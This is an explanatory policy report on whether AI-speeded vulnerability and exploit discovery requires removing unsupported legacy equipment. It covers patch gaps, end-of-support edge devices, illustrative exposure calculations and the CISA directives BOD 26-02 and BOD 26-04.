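# Does AI-accelerated exploit discovery force the mandatory retirement of legacy infrastructure?

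## How software flaws, patches and the end of vendor support work

AI systems can now find software flaws and turn a published fix into a working attack within hours. Does that speed make patching unworkable as a defense for old equipment, and must governments therefore order such equipment out of service?

The question involves two problems that are older than AI. Vendors ship software with flaws and patch them later, and owners keep equipment running after the vendor has stopped patching it. In Euronews' *What Europe's fridge hacks reveal about 'vintage' infrastructure* (2026), a Cisco executive describes ageing infrastructure as a real threat alongside AI and says AI makes it worse. Cisco sells network equipment, including replacements for old equipment, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of how flaws are found, how patches reach machines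 and what vendors stop doing when support ends.

### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Suppose a researcher studying a firewall finds that an overlong login request makes the device run commands of the sender's choosing. The researcher writes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, and reports the flaw to the vendor. The vendor checks the report, then writes, tests and releases a patch. The firewall's owners may or may not install it.

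*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how flaws are customarily disclosed. The finder gives the vendor a fixed period to patch the flaw, commonly 90 days, and publishes the details when it runs out. This practice relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. That used to be a reasonable assumption, since one estimate cited in the review is that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws with no patch yet) in a year. It seems less reliable now. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, within six weeks of each other, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

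At some point the flaw receives a CVE record, a public entry with a number that everyone can use to refer to the same vulnerability. Many vendors assign numbers for their own products. MITRE, a US non-profit, assigns them for other products as a last resort, and will accept a request from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or cannot be reached. The number can exist before the flaw is public. *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE programme's podcast We Speak CVE, lists three states for a record (reserved, published and rejected) and a tag for products that were already unsupported when the flaw received its number. Owners of a product with this tag should not expect a patch.

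An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. A proof of concept may only crash the firewall, and getting from a crash to control of the device can take much more work. Once an attacker has a working exploit, every unpatched firewall of that model is a possible target.

Installing the patch is the last step, and it is slow. In large organisations, a patch for the software on staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. Some patches also fail to remove the flaw completely, including about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in one study.

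Real cases often depart from this order. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating exploits from patches, found that 97.1% of the flaws in its dataset had a patch before any public report. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147, because a minority of flaws went unreported for much longer. During that gap the fix is public, but the people who need it may not have been told that it matters. Flaws can also become public before a patch exists. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) reported that a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software became public in October 2026 with neither a patch nor a CVE record. Anyone within radio range of an affected router could take full control of it without the Wi-Fi password.

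### Zero-days, n-days and what a patch reveals

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists. An n-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has disclosed and patched, but that remains open on systems whose owners have not installed the patch. Some researchers call it a "1-day" in the period just after the patch is released. A zero-day can later become an n-day. If attackers exploit the firewall's login flaw in March and the vendor releases a patch on 1 April, the flaw is a zero-day until that date and an n-day afterwards on every firewall still running the old version.

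Zero-days and n-days call for different defences. Owners can't patch a zero-day until a patch is released, and the wait can be long. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. For an n-day, a patch is already available and the owner only has to install it.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, and the vendor can do little about it. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) points out that a patch shows that a flaw existed and which region of the code the vendor changed to remove it. Attackers can find the change by comparing the old and new versions, a technique known as patch diffing. For example, they might find that two versions of a firewall's software are nearly identical, except that the new login routine has an extra check on the length of the request. They then know roughly what to send to a firewall that lacks the check.

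This is harder than it sounds because vendors usually ship compiled programs, and compiling strips out the variable names, comments and structure that make source code readable. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), which tests AI agents on this task, the agent has to reconstruct the program's behaviour with disassemblers and debuggers, then run the program to check its guesses. Some patches also reveal nothing useful. *Patch2Vuln* notes that many of those in Linux distributions add precautionary checks, or limits that are hard to trigger from outside.

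That labour used to give defenders time. The quicker cases took days or weeks after a patch's release, according to TechTarget's *An introduction to binary diffing for ethical hackers*. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners, has since written browser exploits from public patches within hours. The time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system, called the patch gap, was always a period of risk, and AI lets an attacker use more of it.

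### When the vendor stops

All of this assumes that the vendor is still writing patches. The OpenEoX project is trying to standardise the dates that mark the stages of a product's life. *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (Harband and Roguski, 2026) lists four: general availability, when the product first goes on sale; end of sales; end of security support, when patches stop; and end of life, when all remaining support stops. Many vendors also sell extended support, a further period of fixes.

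IBM can support a version of its mainframe operating system, z/OS, for years after it stops selling it. IBM released version 3.1 in September 2023 and withdrew it from sale in January 2026. Ordinary service continues until September 2028, and an IBM release chart shows extended defect support until September 2031. Under IBM's *Service policy*, the company intends to give at least twelve months' notice before service ends.

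Harband and Roguski observe, however, that users may not know that a product's support has ended, because vendors publish the dates inconsistently or not at all. The meanings of abbreviations vary too, since "EoS" means end of sales in OpenEoX, while "EOS" means end of support on IBM's lifecycle page *z/OS_3.2.0*.

*Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines network equipment as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or updates it with patches. After support ends, attackers keep looking for flaws that the vendor is no longer trying to find or fix.

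A legacy system is an old system still in use, and its age is a poor guide to whether it is still supported. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ranks 11 federal systems as most in need of modernisation. The oldest, a 60-year-old Defense Department system, has supported hardware and software, while the youngest, a 23-year-old system at the Department of the Interior, does not.

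One of the systems the GAO lists as supported is 59 years old and belongs to the Treasury. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies it as the Business Master File, a tax database dating from 1965. Its code is in COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer programmers know. That is a serious problem for the tax service, but a vendor can still fix flaws found in the underlying products.

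The Linksys E1200 home router is almost half a century newer, but it no longer receives updates. In May 2025 the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* warned that criminals were breaking into such routers with variants of malware called TheMoon, and that proxy services were exploiting the routers. A proxy service routes its customers' traffic through other people's connections, which hides where the traffic comes from. The models the FBI named included the E1200 and others released between 2009 and 2011, according to SlashGear's *The FBI Says These Wi-Fi Routers Are Unsafe, And Here's Why*. A compromised router may still work normally for its owner.

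A new firewall with years of support ahead is in a better position than the router, but it is still not safe. In 2025, during an ongoing attack campaign, CISA issued an emergency directive about two flaws in Cisco firewalls, one of which let an attacker run code on the device remotely. Agencies had to check all affected product lines for signs of a break-in, then disconnect devices past end of support and upgrade those staying in service. Vendor support let the owners of newer devices keep using them afterwards, though it had not kept attackers out.

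The GAO's figures fit this. Seven of its 11 systems operate with known vulnerabilities, but only four have unsupported hardware or software and one system's support status is unknown, so at least two supported systems have known vulnerabilities.

### Why edge devices matter most

Routers and firewalls are edge devices, which sit where an organisation's network meets the internet. A router directs traffic, and a firewall controls which connections may pass. Other edge devices include VPN gateways, which let staff connect from outside, and load balancers, which spread incoming requests across several servers.

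Edge devices are exposed to attack because they have to be reachable. An organisation can put a payroll server behind a firewall, but the firewall itself has to face the internet, where anyone can send it traffic. Attackers scan for such devices in bulk. Breaking into one is also valuable to them. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes CISA's reasoning that edge devices have privileged access to the network behind them and often connect to the systems that check users' identities. An intruder can then move on to modern, fully patched machines. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* uses the word "beachhead" for this kind of foothold.

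Monitoring is also weaker at the network edge. The security software that monitors laptops and servers for odd behaviour generally cannot run on a router or firewall, so an intruder there may go unnoticed for a long time. CISA's fact sheet refers readers to British guidance, which recommends that makers of network devices build in better monitoring and forensic features.

Yet these devices stay in place for years, largely because they still work. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why businesses replace equipment that still works*, notes that hardware can keep running after its manufacturer stops fixing its security flaws, and the traffic passing through it does not change on the day support ends. Godwin (2026), in *Can you still use your router if it doesn't get firmware updates?*, also calls routers "set-and-forget" devices. Replacing one costs money and usually interrupts the connection everyone depends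 on, and afterwards the network does what it did before.

### The exposure window

A simple subtraction ties these pieces together:

exposure window = date of the patch's installation − date on which an exploit becomes available

In the firewall example, the patch is released on 1 April. If attackers have an exploit on 11 April and the owner installs the patch on 1 May, the window is 20 days. If AI lets attackers build the exploit on the day of release, the window grows to 30 days. If the flaw was a zero-day with an exploit in circulation since 1 March, it is 61 days. If the owner installs the patch on 5 April, before the 11 April exploit, the result is negative, which means there is no exposure.

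When no patch will come, the window closes only when the owner removes the device. Suppose an unsupported router has the same flaw and its owner unplugs it four years later. Bringing the exploit forward by ten days lengthens the exposure by less than 1%, whereas it lengthened the supported firewall's window by half. Faster exploit-building therefore makes the most difference to equipment that still gets patches, and removal orders don't usually target that equipment. For the old router, the main danger AI adds is that more people will find more flaws in it, none of which anyone will fix.

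The window measures how long attackers could exploit a flaw, but they may never do so. An owner can also make an old system much harder to reach by cutting it off from other networks, though the window stays open. The window's starting date is uncertain because outsiders see only the first public exploit or the first known attack, and a private exploit may be older than either.

### What "forces" could mean

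Whether AI "forces" retirement depends on what "forces" means. It could mean that retirement is a practical necessity because owners have no other way to keep the exposure window short enough. That is a factual claim, and it could easily be true of an unsupported router on the open internet but false of a supported mainframe.

"Mandatory" could also mean legally required. In the United States, a binding operational directive is a compulsory order to federal agencies, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, and BOD 26-02 already requires civilian agencies to stop using unsupported edge devices. Everyone else is only encouraged to do so. A small firm with a 2011 router may need to replace it even though it has no legal duty to.

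Officials may also choose retirement as a policy after weighing its cost against the risk and against other uses of the money. They may also understand the risks and still decide to keep the systems. In July 2025 the GAO asked Congress to consider requiring agencies to write modernisation plans for their most critical legacy systems, a much weaker measure than ordering the systems switched off. Congress had not acted on the request by February 2026.

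## The case for ordering unsupported equipment out of service

A modernisation plan leaves old equipment running until somebody carries the plan out, and some officials want more than that. When CISA issued BOD 26-02 in February 2026, Nick Andersen, its executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that unsupported devices "should never remain on enterprise networks", Cybersecurity Dive reported. With AI added, the argument for ordering them off has five steps:

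1. AI increases the number of flaws that people find and shortens the time before attackers use them.
2. Unsupported equipment gets no fixes.
3. Owners can't shield exposed equipment well enough by other means.
4. Owners don't replace it voluntarily.
5. So governments have to order its removal.

The argument depends less on its first step than it seems to. If unsupported equipment already collects flaws that nobody fixes, and its owners can't shield it and won't replace it, there is a case for ordering it out of service even without AI. AI could still make that case more urgent, or extend it to equipment that used to be safe enough to leave alone.

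### How well the premises hold

The premise about AI is that it uncovers more flaws and helps attackers exploit them faster. The best-known example of AI finding more flaws is the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws found with Claude Mythos, compared with 22 found with the previous version of Claude, according to a security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*. The increase may be smaller for a typical old router, which runs compiled software, because Firefox's source code is public. On speed, Verizon claimed when it announced its 2026 data breach report that attackers' use of AI had cut the time available for defence "from months to mere hours", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

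Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview would help if attackers had nothing comparable, but the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, thinks this is no longer safe to assume. It warned that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, can reproduce many of the Mythos discoveries, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) instead describes Mythos as a "real but incremental step", though it also warns that people tend to overlook large changes that arrive in increments. The report later examines two kinds of evidence on this disagreement: laboratory tests of what AI can do, and dated records of first attacks, which indicate whether attackers are moving sooner.

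Unsupported equipment, almost by definition, gets no fixes. Sometimes, though, the vendor still supports the device and has dropped only the software version running on it, so the owner can install a newer one. Some vendors also sell extended support, as IBM does for z/OS. Where neither option exists, patches for newer equipment may add to the owner's risk. If an old firewall shares code with a model that the vendor still supports, attackers can study each patch for the newer model and look for the same flaw in the older one, which will not be patched.

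How much the missing fixes matter in practice depends on how many of the edge devices that attackers break into are unsupported. If most still have vendor support, removing every unsupported device would not prevent most of the break-ins.

An owner can often isolate an old payroll server but not an old VPN gateway, because any filter placed in front of the gateway becomes the new edge device. CISA's fact sheet says owners who can't replace a device immediately can run the latest supported software version as a stopgap, which addresses flaws known by the time of that update but not those found later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Not all mitigations are created equal* adds that defenders are currently not very good at either implementing mitigations or patching. The claim that mitigations can't substitute for replacement is much weaker for equipment deep inside a network, and how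 far it applies there depends on how well isolation has worked for owners of old systems.

The US government is a good example of an owner that doesn't act until it is forced to. Circular A-130, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), already required agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible" and budget for the change. Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation* reprints the passage from the background section of BOD 26-02. CISA and foreign partners had also published guidance on edge device security a year before the directive, according to Washington Technology's *CISA orders agencies to patch and replace end-of-life devices, citing active exploitation* (2026), but in 2026 CISA still thought it needed an order with dates.

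Owners may leave unsupported equipment in place because they have forgotten it, as well as because they are reluctant to replace it. In *Vulnerability flood is here*, Sophos, which sells firewalls, blames a mass of forgotten end-of-life network devices for a campaign it calls Pacific Rim, in which attackers used edge devices to reach nuclear energy suppliers, military hospitals and government ministries. Where devices have been forgotten, requiring owners to take an inventory might do as much good as requiring them to remove equipment. Evidence on patching delays, replacement costs and earlier removal orders helps show how much compulsion owners need.

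Even if all four premises are true, an order needs a further reason, because people are normally free to take risks with their own property. The obvious reason is harm to others, such as the people criminals attack through a hijacked router. A government doesn't need this justification to give orders to its own departments, so the case is easier to make for federal equipment than for private equipment. Instead of requiring removal, a government could also require owners to isolate the equipment or manufacturers to support it for longer.

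### Two effects of AI, worked through

More flaws and faster attacks are separate dangers, though people who invoke AI in this debate often treat them as one. The exposure window distinguishes them for a single flaw, and a small calculation with illustrative figures extends the distinction to a steady stream of flaws.

Suppose people find four exploitable flaws a year in a firewall, and its owner installs each patch 43 days after the vendor releases it. Verizon's 2026 report gives 43 days as the median time organisations took to fully patch a flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, according to CyberScoop. Suppose also that a working exploit used to appear 30 days after the patch's release, and that AI shortens this to one day.

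With the exploit on day 30, each flaw is open to attack for 13 days. With the exploit on day 1, it is open for 42. The average number of open flaws at any moment is the number of flaws per year multiplied by the days each stays open, divided by 365:

day 30: 4 × 13 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.14

day 1: 4 × 42 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.46

Now suppose people find the same four flaws a year in an unsupported firewall. No patches arrive, so after two years it has about eight unpatched flaws. An earlier exploit only affects whether the most recent flaw counts yet. For this device, the days run from the flaw's disclosure because there is no patch.

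| Flaws found per year | Exploit appears | Supported firewall: average open flaws | Unsupported firewall: open flaws after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | day 30 | 0.14 | 7.7 |
| 4 | day 1 | 0.46 | 8.0 |
| 8 | day 30 | 0.28 | 15.3 |
| 8 | day 1 | 0.92 | 16.0 |

Faster exploits add about 0.32 open flaws to each firewall, which more than triples the supported firewall's total and raises the unsupported one's by about 4%. They mainly harm owners who patch slowly. An owner who installs patches on day 5 goes from zero open flaws to only 0.04. Doubling the rate of discovery mainly harms owners of unsupported equipment, because it doubles both totals, adding less than half a flaw to the supported firewall and about eight to the unsupported one.

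Some official advice confuses unsupported systems with unpatched ones. The State of Michigan's *Cyber Snapshot* (2026) warns that attackers now often target flaws within hours of disclosure, leaving organisations with "unsupported or unpatched systems" less time to respond. It then recommends more frequent patching, which is sensible for unpatched systems but useless for those that no longer receive patches. Sophos makes a similar mistake when it asks readers to imagine its forgotten devices facing attackers who can build exploits in hours instead of weeks.

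An attacker needs only one open flaw. If flaws turn up at random at a rate of four a year, the supported firewall has at least one open flaw about 13% of the time when exploits take 30 days, and about 37% of the time when they take one day. After two years, the unsupported firewall has at least one with a probability above 99.9%, whatever the speed of exploits. Attackers can already get in when there are eight open flaws, so going to sixteen only gives them more choice and perhaps an easier way in.

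AI may matter most for obscure equipment that was safe mainly because nobody looked for flaws in it. Suppose people used to find one exploitable flaw per decade in an unsupported device. The chance that it has a known, unpatched flaw after two years is about 18%. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the chance rises to about 86%. On these assumptions, AI greatly strengthens the case for removing equipment that attackers used to ignore, but adds little to the already strong case for removing a notorious old firewall.

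The model is greatly simplified, with a single patching time of 43 days and a constant rate of discovery. Patching times vary widely, so a real average would differ, and the rate of discovery will change too. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) notes that the Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed will never again be available to attackers, and predicts that automatic finding and fixing will become a normal part of software development. Supported products might then run short of easy flaws while unsupported ones keep all of theirs, which would widen the gap in the table.

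In the model, the supported firewall does well only because its owner installs the patches. Without them, it accumulates flaws just as the old one does, and also has about eight after two years. This weakens the case for removal, because an organisation that neglected its old router for a decade may well neglect the new one. A removal order therefore works best with some continuing duty to maintain the replacement.

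### BOD 26-02, step by step

BOD 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, is the clearest example of such an order in force. According to the directive's preamble, reproduced in *Binding Operational Directives BOD 26-02* (TripleHelix, 2026), federal law authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue binding directives that implement OMB's cybersecurity policies, and obliges agencies to comply. BOD 26-02 implements Circular A-130, so agencies already had a duty to get rid of unsupported equipment, and CISA set a schedule for doing so.

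The directive applies to federal civilian agencies. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*, it also covers their contracts for managed network hardware and for services hosted by other companies, so an agency must comply even if a contractor runs its old firewall. The directive exempts national security systems, certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, and services that agencies buy through the FedRAMP marketplace, a government catalogue of cloud services.

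CISA also left out operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. This is a large gap because some of this technology may be the obscure kind whose risk rises most when AI speeds up exploit discovery. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a coalition urged CISA to issue a separate directive on federal operational technology, citing the growing threat from AI. Hackers had attacked such technology in the water sector that summer.

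The directive covers edge devices such as firewalls, routers, load balancers, switches, wireless access points, security appliances and Internet of Things devices. GuidePoint Security's *What is CISA BOD 26-02?* defines edge devices more loosely, including smartwatches, medical instruments and industrial controllers. That definition reflects another meaning of "edge", processing data close to where it originates, and is hard to reconcile with the directive's exclusion of operational technology.

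To get agencies started, CISA compiled a list of edge devices that had lost support or soon would, with each product's name, version number and end-of-support date. It has not published the list. Andersen explained that other organisations may have technology that doesn't match a list built around federal networks, Washington Technology reported. But CISA also urges those organisations to follow the directive, and they have to work out for themselves which of their devices would be on the list.

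The duties then run to a fixed timetable:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| At once, and from then on | Update edge devices running unsupported software to a version that the vendor supports, unless the update would harm mission-critical functions |
| 5 May 2026 (3 months) | Report to CISA which devices on its list they are using |
| 5 February 2027 (12 months) | Remove listed devices whose support ends on or before that date, and report the removals; give CISA an inventory of all edge devices, listed or not, that are unsupported or will be within a year |
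| 5 August 2027 (18 months) | Remove all remaining unsupported edge devices they have identified, and report the removals |
| 5 February 2028 (24 months) | Have a process for continuously finding devices that are losing support, and remove each one by the date its support ends |

News reports often reduced this to a one-year deadline, as in The Record's *CISA gives federal agencies one year to rip out end-of-life devices*. That deadline applies only to devices on the list. Suppose an agency has a listed firewall that lost support in 2023, a listed router whose support ends in December 2026, and an unlisted VPN gateway that lost support in 2024. The agency must remove the firewall and the router by February 2027, even though the vendor was still patching the router when CISA issued the directive. It can keep the gateway until August 2027, although the gateway lost support two years before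 the router.

The 24-month duty is probably the most important in the long run. The earlier deadlines clear a backlog, but from February 2028 agencies have to remove a device before it becomes unsupported. In terms of the calculation above, this keeps flaws from accumulating. Agencies must also plan and budget for a replacement while the old device still works and gets patches, when people are least inclined to do so.

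The exception for mission-critical functions applies to the duty to update software. Neither Cybersecurity Dive nor the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a similar exception to the removal deadlines. Agencies report each step to CISA, which monitors progress with OMB but does not fine agencies that fall behind.

CISA called the threat "imminent", yet some devices can stay in service for 18 months. Andersen said that agencies needed time for a thorough inventory and that the schedule let them spread the work over several budget years. CISA has moved much faster when it knew of an attack on a particular product. *ED 25-03*, its 2025 emergency directive on Cisco firewalls, gave agencies until 30 September to permanently disconnect ASA models whose support had ended or was about to, even if they had found no sign of a break-in. An agency that couldn't do this had to install Cisco's latest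 updates by 26 September, report the critical need that prevented disconnection and plan for the device's eventual removal. An emergency order like this covers a few models and takes effect within days, after attacks have begun, while BOD 26-02 is slower but covers products that nobody is known to have attacked yet.

### The reasons CISA gave

CISA justified BOD 26-02 by citing "widespread exploitation campaigns by advanced threat actors" and the access that edge devices give an intruder to the rest of a network. It did not mention AI in the directive's background section or the accompanying fact sheet. According to The Record, Andersen told reporters that some of the attackers had ties to nation states and that the directive was not a response to any one incident.

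The dates fit this account, since CISA issued the directive two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AI tools were already finding flaws by then and may have influenced the directive, but CISA evidently thought it could justify removal without mentioning them. The calculation suggests CISA was right, because a commonly attacked device that has gone two years without patches is almost certainly open to attack at either speed. The most prominent removal order so far is therefore poor evidence that AI forces governments to issue such orders.

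### The British "patch wave" warning

British officials did connect AI with replacing old equipment. In early May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that sufficiently skilled people could use AI to exploit "technical debt" on a large scale. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* explains the term as insecure or outdated code that has built up in digital infrastructure over decades. Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" across all types of software, driven by events rather than law, and told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as vendors deal with newly found flaws.

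Most of his advice, as summarised in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026), concerns patching. Organisations should reduce what they expose to the internet, then secure the perimeter and work inwards. They should turn on automatic updates where they can, including "hot patching", which installs a fix without interrupting the service. Where they can't automate, they should rank updates by risk and immediately patch any critical flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Updating should be the default except for safety-critical systems. The NCSC also wants vendors to design software that prevents whole classes of flaw or contains the damage.

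Whitehouse then wrote that owners will need to replace technologies that can't receive updates "or bring them back within support", especially where they are exposed to the outside. On this view, the problem is the lack of patches, and removal is only one way to solve it. If the vendor is willing, the owner of a critical system could buy extended support and keep it running. An agency with such a contract might even argue that BOD 26-02 doesn't cover the device, since CISA defines unsupported devices as those their vendors no longer maintain. However, CISA's list does give each device a fixed end-of-support date. Extended support probably isn't an option for a forgotten router that its maker has abandoned.

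The warning is advice, with no deadline and no requirement to report an inventory or explain why an old device is still running. New Zealand's cyber agency had taken the same approach in April with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (NCSC New Zealand, 2026), its guidance for senior leaders and network defenders on how AI affects the speed and scale of attacks. If the premise about voluntary replacement is right, owners who ignored earlier advice will mostly ignore this too. A patch wave could even slow replacement, because the same staff would be busy installing updates.

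The US government's own response to AI, in June, also centred on patching. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to release directives that would "expedite and prioritize" the defence of civilian federal systems. It also ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The order lists modernising government systems among its aims but does not require the removal of unsupported equipment. On 10 June CISA issued BOD 26-04, on ranking security updates by risk, and this time it cited AI, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*.

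## The case for faster patching ranked by risk

BOD 26-04 keeps patching as the main defence but changes its order and speed. Federal civilian agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and can leave many others until the next upgrade. CISA (2026) also recommends the approach to organisations outside the federal government.

Attackers use only a small minority of disclosed flaws. Building a reliable exploit takes work, so they tend to concentrate on flaws in common products that they can easily reach. If owners patch those flaws within days, they may be able to keep up with faster attackers without patching everything faster.

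Suppose an agency has 10,000 flaws to fix, attackers will use 100 of them, and staff can fix 200 a day. If staff work in random order, the job takes 50 days and a dangerous flaw waits about 25 days on average. If they could identify the dangerous flaws in advance, they could fix those first, in half a day. If AI doubled the number of flaws, including the dangerous ones, the average wait in random order would rise to about 50 days, but staff who could identify the dangerous flaws would still fix them all in one day.

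Nobody can identify exactly which flaws attackers will exploit. A known attack is the best clue, but it comes too late for the first victim. Attackers may also start targeting many flaws they ignored when exploits took a lot of skill to build, once AI makes that work easier. A useful ranking therefore has to account for likely attacks as well as known ones.

### How CISA ranks a flaw

CISA sets each deadline with four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the definitions:

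- **Exposure:** can strangers reach the affected machine over the internet or another public network?
- **KEV status:** is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Technical impact:** does the exploit give the attacker total control of the software, or only partial control?

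Crashing a service counts as partial control, while an exploit that reliably reveals login credentials counts as total. The agency works out for itself whether a machine is exposed, and CISA publishes answers to the other three questions. Four questions with two answers each make sixteen combinations:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
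|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not in KEV, internal machine** | next upgrade | next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Not in KEV, exposed machine** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **In KEV, internal machine** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + intrusion check |
| **In KEV, exposed machine** | 14 days | 3 days + intrusion check | 3 days | 3 days + intrusion check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a flaw with three or more of the four risk factors needs a patch within three days. The table's top tier follows this rule exactly. In the lower tiers, the deadline also depends on which factors are present, since a KEV listing alone brings a 14-day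 deadline while total control alone brings no fixed deadline. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, says deferral is reserved for flaws with none of the risk factors, which is slightly too strict.

The firewall with the faulty login page is exposed, a script can attack every such device on the internet, and the exploit gives total control. The agency therefore has three days to patch it, even if nobody has attacked the flaw yet, and must also check for intruders once CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue. A flaw in an internal payroll server might also give total control, but only if an attacker first tricks a particular employee into opening a file. With no known attacks and no reliable way to automate the trick, the agency can wait for the server's next upgrade. If attackers start using the flaw and CISA lists it, the deadline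 becomes 14 days.

CISA made a similar distinction between two real flaws in August 2026, according to ComplianceHub.wiki (2026). It gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in NetScaler, a family of load balancers and VPN gateways, and two weeks to fix a 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux library for managing user accounts. Attackers can exploit the NetScaler flaw from the internet, whereas only someone already on the machine can exploit the libuser flaw.

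The libuser case also shows a limitation of the table. Its exposure rating is based on whether the machine is publicly exposed, not whether an attacker can reach the flaw from outside. If CISA rated the libuser flaw's impact as total, an agency running the library on a public web server would have three days to patch it and would also have to check for intrusion, even though an attacker would first need another way into the server.

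### What three days could achieve

The firewall calculation from the case for removal gives a rough idea of how much these deadlines could help. When an exploit appeared one day after the patch's release, the slow owner left each flaw open for 42 days. An owner who installs the patch on day 3 leaves it open for two days, and with four flaws a year, an average of about 0.02 are open at any moment. Installing it on day 14 leaves the flaw open for 13 days, the same as for the slow owner before AI. For equipment that still gets patches, faster patching can therefore cancel out a large gain in attackers' speed.

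These figures make BOD 26-04 look better than it is, because its clock does not start when the patch is released. According to the directive's text, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency identifies the flaw on a machine and records it in a federal dashboard, whichever comes first. If an agency takes a week to notice the login flaw, its three-day deadline falls on day 10, when the flaw has been open for nine days. Even if the agency notices the flaw at once, an attacker who builds an exploit within hours has most of three days to use it.

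CISA evidently expects attackers to break into some agencies' systems before they are patched, because in three of the sixteen combinations it requires "forensic triage", a quick examination for signs of a break-in. Elastio's *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy* quotes CISA's reason: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." An intruder who got into the firewall on Monday may have created an extra administrator account, and a patch on Wednesday won't delete it.

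Inside Privacy summarises CISA's recommended schedule for this check, which starts when the flaw is added to the KEV catalogue. Within two hours, an agency works out whether it needs the check and sets up communications that don't rely on possibly compromised systems. By the end of the first day, staff copy the data in memory, which disappears when a machine loses power, and only then install the patch. They also start to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder. On the second day, they look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines and signs of stolen data. A written report is due by hour 72.

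That is a lot of skilled work for three days, and it takes time from the same people who do the patching. Butera said CISA could help agencies with the analysis.

### How the rules changed

The two directives that BOD 26-04 replaced each focused on one of the four questions. BOD 19-02, from April 2019, covered flaws in internet-accessible systems. BOD 22-01, from November 2021, covered flaws with known attacks and introduced the KEV catalogue. Tenable explains that BOD 22-01 gave agencies 14 days to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number was old, regardless of how exposed the machine was or how much control the exploit gave. The directive did not require agencies to check for intruders.

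The option to defer doesn't relax the rules for flaws that attackers are using. Every KEV flaw now has a deadline of 14 days or less, including the old ones that used to get six months. Agencies can defer only flaws that are on internal machines and have no known attacks, and neither of the earlier directives was aimed at these.

A bigger change is that a flaw can now get the shortest deadline before any attack is known. Under BOD 22-01, the deadline applied only after someone had been attacked. Now an agency has three days to fix an exposed machine if attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control. This is sensible if AI shortens the time between disclosure and the first attack, because waiting for evidence of an attack could leave no time to patch.

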